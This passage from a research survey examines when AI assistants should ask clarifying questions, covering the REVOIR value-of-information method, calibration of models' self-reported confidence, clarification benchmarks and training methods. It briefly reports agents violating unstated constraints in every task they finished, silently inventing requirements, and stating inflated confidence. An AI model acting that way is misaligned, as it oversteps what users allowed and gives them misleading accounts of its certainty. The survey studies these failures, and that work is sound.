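Part of REVOIR's own shift may come from a shortcut. It sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the weight of the most likely guess, instead of simulating whether the user would object. For the pie this gives 0.5, which is right. But the shortcut assumes that an answer the user would correct has no value. Suppose a wrong pie is worth 6 and Alice is too polite to complain. Baking apple is then worth 8 and asking is worth 9, so the robot should ask. REVOIR adds 0.5 · 9 for a second attempt that will never happen, which raises the value of baking to 12.5, so the robot bakes. CondAmbigQA gives partial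 credit for partly correct answers, so the same error could have overstated the value of acting there.

### How closely the simulated users resembled people

Relying on corrections works only if people notice mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had university members read logged conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where the simulated user had rejected the answer. Several answers they accepted looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users would probably accept more wrong answers than the simulated user did, which makes waiting for a correction riskier than it was in the experiment.

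A separate test gave REVOIR a wrong model of the user. The simulated user had a 0.2 probability of answering a question with an empty reply such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's imagined users never gave. REVOIR still had the highest correctness on both Llama models when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, information gain scored at most 0.004 higher than REVOIR with the smaller model, but asked about twice as many questions. With that model, REVOIR and information gain also continued to perform well when up to 90 percent of replies were empty, while ReAct got worse.

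This is a mild kind of error, because an empty reply wastes a question but doesn't point the assistant toward a wrong meaning. The test did not include users who answer confidently and wrongly, or who use words differently from the imagined user. And since performance held up when nine replies in ten were empty, the replies may not have been contributing much.

### Breakfasts with hidden preferences

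The second experiment used ADAPT, a text simulation in which an assistant prepares breakfast for someone with preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. It has eight tasks, 16 simulated people and more than 230 objects. The score is the share of the person's preferences that the final state of the kitchen satisfies.

REVOIR needed two changes to handle a task this long. First, to estimate the value of acting, the language model wrote a complete plan, predicted the state of the kitchen afterwards, and judged which preferences that state satisfied. Second, REVOIR's belief about the person could be "joint", covering six complete profiles, or "factored", giving each of 16 possible preferences its own probability. In the table, "known people" are those whose preferences the designers used for training or as examples, and REVOIR's results use the best update method for each form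 of belief.

| Method (Llama-3.1-70B) | Known people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asking | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, joint belief, no examples | 35.7% | 36.4% | 2.2–2.4 |
| REVOIR, factored belief, no examples | 51.5% | 51.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, factored belief, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
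| Knowing all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with about 44 percent for the fine-tuned assistant, which asked roughly five times as many questions. The 58.8 percent figure is somewhat inflated because the prompt then contained the preferences of the person REVOIR was serving, so the result for new people is a fairer measure.

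In the rows without examples, REVOIR did no better than ReAct when its belief covered complete profiles, but it gained about 15 points when it kept a separate probability for each preference, while asking roughly the same number of questions. Both versions used the same rule for asking, so the gain came from the belief. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not report information gain on this task, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

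Asking only twice isn't necessarily a strength either. A question subtracted 0.0005 here, so it was worth asking if it raised the share of satisfied preferences by a tenth of a percentage point. REVOIR stopped asking even though full knowledge would have added 7 to 10 points to its best results. Either each remaining question looked useless by itself, or the estimates were too rough to show small gains. The simulated household also made REVOIR's job easier, because the same language model, with similar instructions, played both the person and the imagined people that REVOIR consulted.

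### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a language model that reasons at length before replying can work out the value of a question without a separate program. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Correctness rose only a little and not steadily, and above the "low" setting the model asked very few questions. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. The extra reasoning probably went into composing a better answer instead of deciding whether the user's question was clear. REVOIR ran with reasoning switched off, or at the minimum setting if the model didn't allow that.

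More reasoning may not improve the probabilities in REVOIR's calculation either. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave more accurate estimates, but it found no consistent relationship between reasoning effort and accuracy.

Stronger models have appeared since, and tests of some suggest that they still rarely ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3 on 48 computer tasks. Each task had one complete description and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was vague or missing. The study also varied the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. The choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of the incomplete tasks in three harnesses, and in 26.6 percent in the fourth.

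The agents were worst at asking about constraints on what they were allowed to do. When the description left out a constraint, they finished 77.5 percent of the tasks and violated the constraint in every one they finished. The study estimated that answering their questions would have raised success by 24 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when a constraint was missing. It did not compare levels of reasoning effort, so it doesn't show whether stronger models also ask less when they reason more.

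Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested agents that search the web and write long reports, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. Even when the agents recognized that a request lacked something important, they often filled it in themselves instead of asking. Higher stakes don't seem to make agents much more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used setups on unclear instructions for managing software systems, and hints about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect. An explicit calculation of what an answer would be worth could at least take such hints into account.

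### When one question is not enough

REVOIR models one question, one reply and then the final action. This is enough when a single answer resolves the uncertainty, but some questions are useful only in combination. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want any of 16 pies and will only answer yes or no. The right pie is worth 10, and each question subtracts 1. A blind guess is worth 10/16, or 0.625. Asking one question that halves the list and then guessing is worth 10/8 − 1, or 0.25, so the one-step rule selects the blind guess. Asking four such questions would identify the pie and be worth 10 − 4 = 6.

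A planner can avoid this by looking further ahead. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) uses the exact solution's formula with a fixed number of steps. The planner computes the best expected reward with d steps remaining from the values with d − 1 remaining.

Looking two questions ahead still isn't enough for the 16 pies, since 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 is less than 0.625. Looking three ahead gives 5 − 3 = 2, so the robot starts asking. But looking further ahead takes much more computation. With five questions and five guesses, REVOIR simulates 25 replies per turn. Looking three questions ahead in the same way would mean simulating 25³, or 15,625, sequences.

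Short-sightedness makes a robot ask too little, but bad estimates can make it ask too much. Dong and colleagues used a similar one-step rule with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on their guessing game with animals and diseases.

| Cost of a question | One-step value of information | Best tuned alternative |
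|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

Short-sightedness can't explain the negative score in the last row. If its probabilities are right, a one-step rule asks only when the expected gain from the next answer exceeds the penalty for asking, so on average it can't do worse than never asking. The negative score suggests that the model overestimated how much it would learn. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where a right answer was worth ten times as much.

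An assistant can also learn the long-run value of asking or answering from experience. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a game in which a shopper mentions "that jacket" and the assistant has to work out which one. A right choice earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each of up to three questions subtracts 0.1. A language model writes one question and one answer, and a small trained component estimates the total reward that would follow each. Training moves this estimate toward the average of two figures: the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation, and the reward the assistant went on to receive. A correct final choice therefore also raises the estimated value of the first question.

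The method chose the ideal number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement learning methods. But the game rarely requires much lookahead. With n equally likely items, a question that halves the list raises the expected reward by 2/n, so asking it is immediately worthwhile if there are fewer than 20 items. About two thirds of the test cases required no questions, and only 36 of 2,483 required three or more. The scripted shopper always told the truth, and the assistant had no work to do between questions.

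### What an answer is worth later in the task

Making the crust before asking Alice requires comparing asking now with asking later, which REVOIR doesn't do. In the breakfast experiment, it asked all its questions before it touched anything, because a one-step estimate is difficult to apply when questions and physical actions alternate. If it worked this way while Alice was at the office, it would wait for her, ask, and then do all the baking, scoring 7 instead of 9.

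Even when the robot can phone her, REVOIR makes it call too early, because it compares only 9 for asking now with 5 for baking on a guess. If there is a 30 percent chance that she will mention the pie herself, making the crust first and asking later only if necessary is worth 10 − 0.7 = 9.3. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines the one-step value of a question in a way that could allow for this. It compares asking now with skipping the question and making the best decisions from then on, which can include asking later. The robot would then compare 9 with 9.3 and make the crust first, but the hard part is estimating the 9.3.

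Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as work proceeds in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the task, in a message written as if the user had forgotten to mention it. The table shows the chance of at least one success in three attempts at short tasks that use software tools.

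| When the information arrives | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal had lost about three quarters of its benefit by 30 percent of the way through the task. Information about an input, such as which data source to use, started with a smaller benefit and lost it more gradually. Each figure comes from at most 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact values are uncertain.

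These results show how much delay hurts agents that do not know an answer is coming. The agents had no reason to start with the parts that every version of the task shared, so much of their early work depended on a guess. An assistant that starts with a shared part, such as the crust, should lose far less by postponing its question.

When current agents decide for themselves when to ask, they don't time their questions well either. In 100 sessions per model on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the missing information is the goal, most of the benefit of asking is already gone by the 43 percent point.

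### Verdicts for REVOIR

REVOIR's belief comes entirely from conversation, and in these experiments no answer or breakfast could do serious harm, so several behaviors remain open.

| Behavior | REVOIR |
|---|---|
| Relevant asking | Kept for single questions, if the guesses and scores are good; misses questions that pay only in combination |
| Postponed asking | Lost: asks before starting any work |
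| Keeping options open | Untested: compares complete answers or plans |
| Caution | Untested: depends on whether the danger is among the guesses |
| Learning from behavior | Kept for answers and corrections; untested for what people do without speaking |
| Deference | Kept for corrections to an answer; untested for stopping an action |

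## Relying on a language model's own report of its uncertainty

REVOIR takes scores from a language model and has a program calculate what an answer would be worth. Many assistants skip this calculation. Instead, the model reports how sure it is, and then the model itself or a simple rule decides whether to ask. This takes only an extra line in the prompt, but it fails if the report is inaccurate or about the wrong kind of uncertainty, or if the assistant ignores it.

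### Ways to get a report

Suppose Alice types "please bake a pie" and a language model picks apple. The easiest way to estimate its uncertainty is to ask it to state its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase from a fixed scale, such as "likely" or "almost certain". Researchers call this verbalized confidence.

Developers can also use the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, but different wordings of the same answer, such as "apple pie" and "a pie with apples", split that probability between them. A variant called P(True) avoids this problem. The developer shows the model its answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "true".

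Sampling agreement needs no access to probabilities. The developer has the model answer ten times, groups the answers by meaning, and counts how many agree.

All of these methods measure confidence in an answer. If the model always picks apple because apple pie is the most common kind, all ten samples will agree even though Alice never mentioned a filling. The remaining method is to ask the model directly whether the request is clear.

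Companies that sell access to a model often hide its word probabilities, and sampling ten answers at every step of a long task takes ten times the computation. Matsnev (2026) argues in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that asking the model to report its uncertainty is therefore the only practical option for most agents built on commercial models.

### Measuring calibration

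A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. For instance, a robot might guess the favorite filling of each of 20 people and report its confidence in each guess.

| Stated confidence | Guesses | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 |

*CALIBER* (2026) lists three common measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of guesses in each group. In this example, it is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.15. A second robot that reported 60 percent for all 20 people would have an error of 0, because 12 of the 20 guesses were right. But its reports wouldn't help anyone decide which people to ask.

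AUROC measures this missing ability as the chance that a right guess has a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The first robot scores 0.71 and the second 0.5, which is no better than a coin flip. The Brier score reflects both qualities because it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and the first robot scores 0.225 while the second scores 0.24.

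For Alice's assistant, accuracy matters most when the reported confidence is high. The right pie is worth 10 and asking subtracts 1, so the assistant should bake without asking only if it is more than 90 percent sure of the filling. In the nut allergy example, it should bake the nut pie without asking only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure that Alice isn't allergic.

### From the first results to current models

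*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, also worked well on many tasks. Models trained to predict whether they would know an answer did this well, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

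In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied models fine-tuned on human feedback, a process that can make a model's word probabilities less reliable. For several commercial models, stated confidence was better calibrated than word probabilities, but the results for Llama 2 were mixed. Xiong and colleagues distinguished calibration from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is the difference between the two robots above.

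By 2026, the best models were fairly well calibrated on some tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when they filled gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, the error was 12 percentage points for Gemini 3.1, 5 for Claude and less than 1 for GPT-5.2. A model can be good at a task and still be poorly calibrated on it. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at filling the gaps but had an average calibration error of 0.27.

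Newer models aren't always better at reporting their uncertainty. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, 0.367, when always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25. Strong models were underconfident on unknowable questions, where they reported the minimum confidence of 25 percent although their guesses were right much more often than that.

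*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a more worrying result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave 123 answers with 90 to 100 percent confidence. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5 percent, but only 83 percent of them were right. Claude Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. If a robot were as overconfident about pie fillings as GPT-5.6 Sol was in this test, it would value baking at 9.85 and asking at 9, so it would bake, even though its pies would actually be worth 8.3 on average.

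A new version of a model can also be more or less willing to admit ignorance than the last. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's system card for the newer model (2026). It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Developers who tuned a rule for one version therefore need to check it again for the next.

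### Reports that change with the wording

Tian and colleagues found that asking for an answer and a confidence together sometimes gave drastically different calibration from asking for them in two steps. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that a scale from 0 to 20 consistently gave more informative confidence reports than the usual 0 to 100. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the bias its title describes, which gives developers a reason not to rely on a model to grade its own plan.

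Larger models seem less sensitive to wording. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), models with up to 32 billion parameters gave less stable reports, especially when they had to choose from a list of phrases. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of the confidence request on 100 questions. The reports from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 across the two wordings, which the paper describes as reasonably stable.

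But a high correlation doesn't mean that a threshold will keep working. If a new wording lowered every reported confidence by 10 points, the old and new reports would correlate perfectly, yet a robot that asks when its reported confidence is below 90 percent would start asking about pies for which it had previously reported 95 percent.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about Alice

Most calibration studies use questions with known answers, so they measure uncertainty about facts. But an assistant also has to know whether it is unsure what the user wants. If the robot doesn't know the right oven temperature, it should look it up, but a cookbook won't help it find out which filling Alice wants.

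*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that asking the user a question reduces ambiguity in a request. It therefore objects that researchers often classify this ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, which by definition no further information can reduce. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

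A single confidence score doesn't separate uncertainty the user could resolve from uncertainty that has to be resolved elsewhere. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 steps in simulated customer-service tasks by where the missing information was. It was in the outside world, such as a database or the company's rules, in 89.1 percent of steps, and with the user in 10.9 percent. In tasks like these, an agent that asked the user whenever it was unsure would mostly be asking the wrong source, though the split would differ in other kinds of work.

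To separate the two, Li and colleagues have a language model propose several interpretations of the user's goal and predict the agent's next action under each one. Write p_k for the probabilities of the next action under interpretation k, p̄ for their average over all interpretations, and H for entropy. Then

uncertainty about the goal = H(p̄) − average of H(p_k)

uncertainty about the world = average of H(p_k)

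Suppose the model proposes ten interpretations of Alice's request for a pie, five for apple, three for blueberry and two for cherry. If each interpretation determines what to do next, the uncertainty about the goal is 1.49 bits and the uncertainty about the world is 0. If the robot also considers two oven temperatures equally likely to be right for every pie, the uncertainty about the world rises to 1 bit and the uncertainty about the goal stays the same. If the uncertainty about the goal is above a limit, the system asks the user. If only the uncertainty about the world is too high, it checks the facts with its tools.

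Alice's favorite house color doesn't change the next action, so it adds nothing to either figure. But the method ignores the stakes, so the robot would ask the easygoing Alice a question. In the customer-service tests, the method succeeded 28.2 percent of the time, 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took fewer steps. The researchers had also trained the component that writes the questions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the split alone.

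### Why agreement can hide ambiguity

*AmbigQA*, a collection of real search questions, is a common test of whether models notice ambiguity, because more than half of its questions have several valid answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested whether six uncertainty measures, based on word probabilities and sampled answers, could identify the ambiguous questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, each measure had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55, barely better than chance. The measures also predicted the model's mistakes less well on ambiguous questions than on clear ones.

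The model's internal activations did better, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) also found internal signals of ambiguity, and showed that changing them had a weak effect on whether the model judged a sentence to be ambiguous. Models therefore seem to represent some ambiguity that their answers don't show.

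A model can't report uncertainty between two readings of a question if it doesn't represent both. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has information about only one film will give the same name in every sample, even though the question is ambiguous.

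Their method, CircleClar, estimates which readings a model knows:

1. The model lists all plausible answers to the question, several times over.
2. For each answer, it rewrites the question so that only that answer fits.
3. It answers the rewritten question several times. The program keeps the original answer if the model reliably returns to it.

If more than one answer remains, the question is ambiguous, judging by this model's output. Larger models produced more of the valid readings, but even the best missed many. For a factual question, a database can supply the missing ones. When an assistant has overlooked something a user might want, the user may be the only one who can point it out.

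### Asking the model whether the request is clear

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 *AmbigQA* questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But when the models were just given questions to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often, although the passages didn't settle what the user meant.

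Most models were noticeably worse at identifying clear questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their success at recognizing ambiguity came from calling too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly identifying roughly 90 percent of the clear questions but only 15 to 27 percent of the ambiguous ones. These were older models, up to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Matsnev tested newer models and used the agent's own report of uncertainty to decide when it must ask the user for clarification. At each step, the agent rates the user's request as 0 if fully specified, 0.5 if at least one detail is open, and 1 if critical details are missing. It must ask if the rating is 0.5 or higher. Separately, it reports its confidence in its next action. The tests used simulated online shopping and household chores, with 100 tasks in each. Half of the requests lacked a detail, such as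 a product's color or where to put a mug.

| Model | Shopping: questions that were needed | Shopping: vague requests caught | Chores: questions that were needed | Chores: vague requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 55% | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 26% | 71% | 73% |

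An agent that asked at random would be right to ask about half the time. In the household tasks, every model did better than that, and almost every question from GPT-5.1 was needed. In shopping, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked mostly about requests that were already complete.

Averaged over the five models, the separate rating still raised F1, which combines the two percentages in the table, by 73 percent in the household tasks compared with a single confidence score. But no threshold suited every model. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduced the share of vague chores that GPT-5.1 caught from 48 to 4 percent. With the same change, DeepSeek-v3.2 asked fewer unnecessary questions and still caught almost every vague request.

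Reporting uncertainty may also distract the model from its task. Across all of Matsnev's tests, the average success rate was 28.6 percent with a simple confidence report and 27.0 percent with the two-part report. In some failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was clear and barely explained its next action.

### When the model has to act on its own report

A model could be well calibrated and still ignore its own uncertainty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by letting models decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining scored 0. A model with confidence c should answer only if

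c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

A model should answer only when its confidence is above 50 percent if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and above about 91 percent if the penalty is 10. The researchers told the models the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, but the models answered almost every question regardless. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then used the formula, rather than the models' own judgment, to decide when each model should answer, based on its stated confidence. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Fixing the decision in this way improved all ten models' scores, but they all stayed below 0, the score for never answering, because the models' stated confidence was too high.

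This experiment suggests that telling a robot how much Alice would hate the wrong pie may not make it ask, although the experiment concerns facts, and declining to answer isn't the same as asking a question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence does influence what models do. Both results can hold if a model's confidence affects its choices but the size of the penalty doesn't.

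### Agents that can ask but haven't been trained for the test

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) studied whether AI agents ask clarifying questions when doing software work. The agents were given vague summaries, written by GPT-4o, of 500 well-described programming problems. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and had the full description of each problem. Unless they were encouraged to ask questions, the agents almost never did, even when the summary left out most of what they needed.

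The researchers then gave agents either the full description or the summary, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed questions, the moderate prompt told the agent to check that it had everything it needed, and the strong prompt described questions as critical to success. The table shows the percentage of vague tasks in which the agent failed to ask, then the percentage of complete tasks in which it asked anyway.

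| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 42 / 10 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 9 / 24 | 10 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 66 / 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31 / 30 | 83 / 8 | 94 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 9 / 95 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 89 percent of the time, one of the best results in this literature for a model not trained to ask questions. Llama's questions had little to do with the missing information, and Deepseek-v2 asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that did useful work first and asked later would have counted as failing to ask.

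Asking helped a great deal when the researchers required it. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89 percent as many problems from the summaries as from the full descriptions, and Llama 54 percent as many. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked roughly four questions about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, mostly right away. In 19 percent of tasks the user told it which files to change, but it tended to search for them anyway. It solved 52 percent of these tasks and 55 percent of the others, so knowing the files made no visible difference.

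Tests of more recent agents have found similar problems. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that agents almost always fail without. Agents with a tool for asking for it rarely used the tool at the right time. According to *ClarEval* (2026), coding agents most often silently pick a likely meaning, for example by taking "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing data. Others ask whether the user needs anything else, or invent a requirement and work to meet it.

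Agents may be most likely to overlook missing information when nothing indicates that it is missing. Huang and colleagues found that agents in AM-Bench rarely asked when restrictions were unclear, and they broke the missing restriction in every task they finished. An agent can tell when it hasn't been given a goal, but it has no particular reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of.

### How often agents ask in real use

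Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive user sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so this behavior is at least partly trained.

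Claude also sorted the reasons for a sample of these stops:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13 percent of the stops clearly concern an unclear goal. Some of the choices between approaches may also depend on the user's preferences, but many of the other stops concern facts or permission. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). It might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking.

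Anthropic interprets Claude's asking more questions on complex tasks as a sign that it is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of decisions would show the same rise. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each answer changed, and the published figures don't include this.

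### Verdicts for self-reports

The first column below is for a model that decides for itself when to ask, and the second is for a program that applies a fixed rule to the model's report.

| Behavior | The model decides | A program acts on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant asking | Distorted: depends heavily on the prompt, and often misses gaps that matter | Distorted: asks when the request looks vague, whatever the stakes |
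| Postponed asking | Distorted: some models look for the answer first, but others ask at once or never | Lost: asks as soon as the report crosses the limit |
| Keeping options open | Untested | Untested |
| Caution | Lost in tests with known penalties | Distorted: the rule can include the penalty, but inflated confidence undermines it |
| Learning from behavior | Untested | Untested |
| Deference | Untested | Untested |

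## Training language models to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask by rewarding conversations that turn out well. The model gradually learns when a question tends to help. When Alice types "please bake a pie", it asks which filling she wants because similar replies led to good results in training, without weighing three fillings or calculating that an answer is worth 5 points. This approach takes almost no extra computation during use, but whether the model asks depends on the conversations it was trained on.

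### Why raters prefer a guess

When companies fine-tune language models on human preferences, a rater usually compares two possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that this discourages questions, because a guess looks like a complete answer and the rater never sees what a question would have led to.

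In Alice's kitchen, a rater who scores only the next reply gives an apple pie 5 points on average. The same rater gives a question −1, because it bothers Alice and produces no pie. A rater who also saw the pie that followed would give the question 9.

Zhang and colleagues call this explanation speculation, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 finding that models trained on human feedback ask fewer follow-up questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, but the code deletes common words, which the user didn't want. The other reply first asks what the user needs. A language model used to judge helpfulness rated the first reply higher. A test of the code gave both replies 0, because the first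 reply's code was wrong and the second reply contained no code. The question scored far higher than the immediate code only when the reward included the turns that followed.

### Rating the answer that follows the question

Zhang and colleagues therefore rate a question by its outcome. They start with search questions that have one or more accepted answers, and simulate one user for each answer. Every user replies to the clarifying question, and the model then gives each of them a final answer. With k users, the question's score is

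score(q) = (1/k) · Σ [1 if user i gets the right answer, otherwise 0]

With one simulated Alice for each of the three pies, baking apple satisfies one Alice and asking satisfies all three. The only penalty for asking is that the direct answer wins ties. The score weights every meaning equally, so a model trained this way may ask about a meaning that almost nobody has in mind.

The researchers trained three small models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred reply in each pair. They compared the models' scores with those of an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies. The table shows F1, which here measures how well the final answers match what the users wanted.

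| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after copying example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on outcomes beat training on single-reply ratings by 4 to 6 points with every model. But the gain from asking was about as large on unambiguous questions as on ambiguous ones. With Llama 2, for example, F1 on the unambiguous questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3. The simulated user knew the right answer, and its replies could still hint at it even though the researchers removed those that stated it. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from factual help that real users usually can't give.

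The models learned less about when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask a question asked one 56 percent of the time. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7 percent of cases, compared with 52.1 percent for random choice at the same rate. It did better at recognizing clear questions that it could answer correctly without asking, with 61.9 percent accuracy against 55.4 percent for random choice.

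### Better questions or better use of the answers

Andukuri and colleagues work with everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. Mixtral, a language model, plays a user with an invented life story, and GPT-4 uses the story to write an ideal answer for that user. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, receives only the request and has to ask about the user. It holds ten conversations for each pair of request and user, and the program keeps the one that makes the ideal answer most probable. Training on the kept conversations produces a new model, which repeats the process.

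After the model had been trained for two rounds, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's on 72 percent of tasks. When the original model wrote the answers in both cases, so that only the questions differed, GPT-4 preferred the answers based on the trained model's questions at most 57 percent of the time, and 50 percent after a third round. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have required a model that had also learned to use the replies.

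The training data have to include answers as well as questions. When the researchers trained on questions alone, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's ideal answers also failed, because those answers contained personal details that had never come up in conversation, and the model learned to invent such details.

STaR-GATE set the length of each conversation at random, up to three questions. The model never had to decide when to stop, so the method doesn't teach it whether a question is worth asking.

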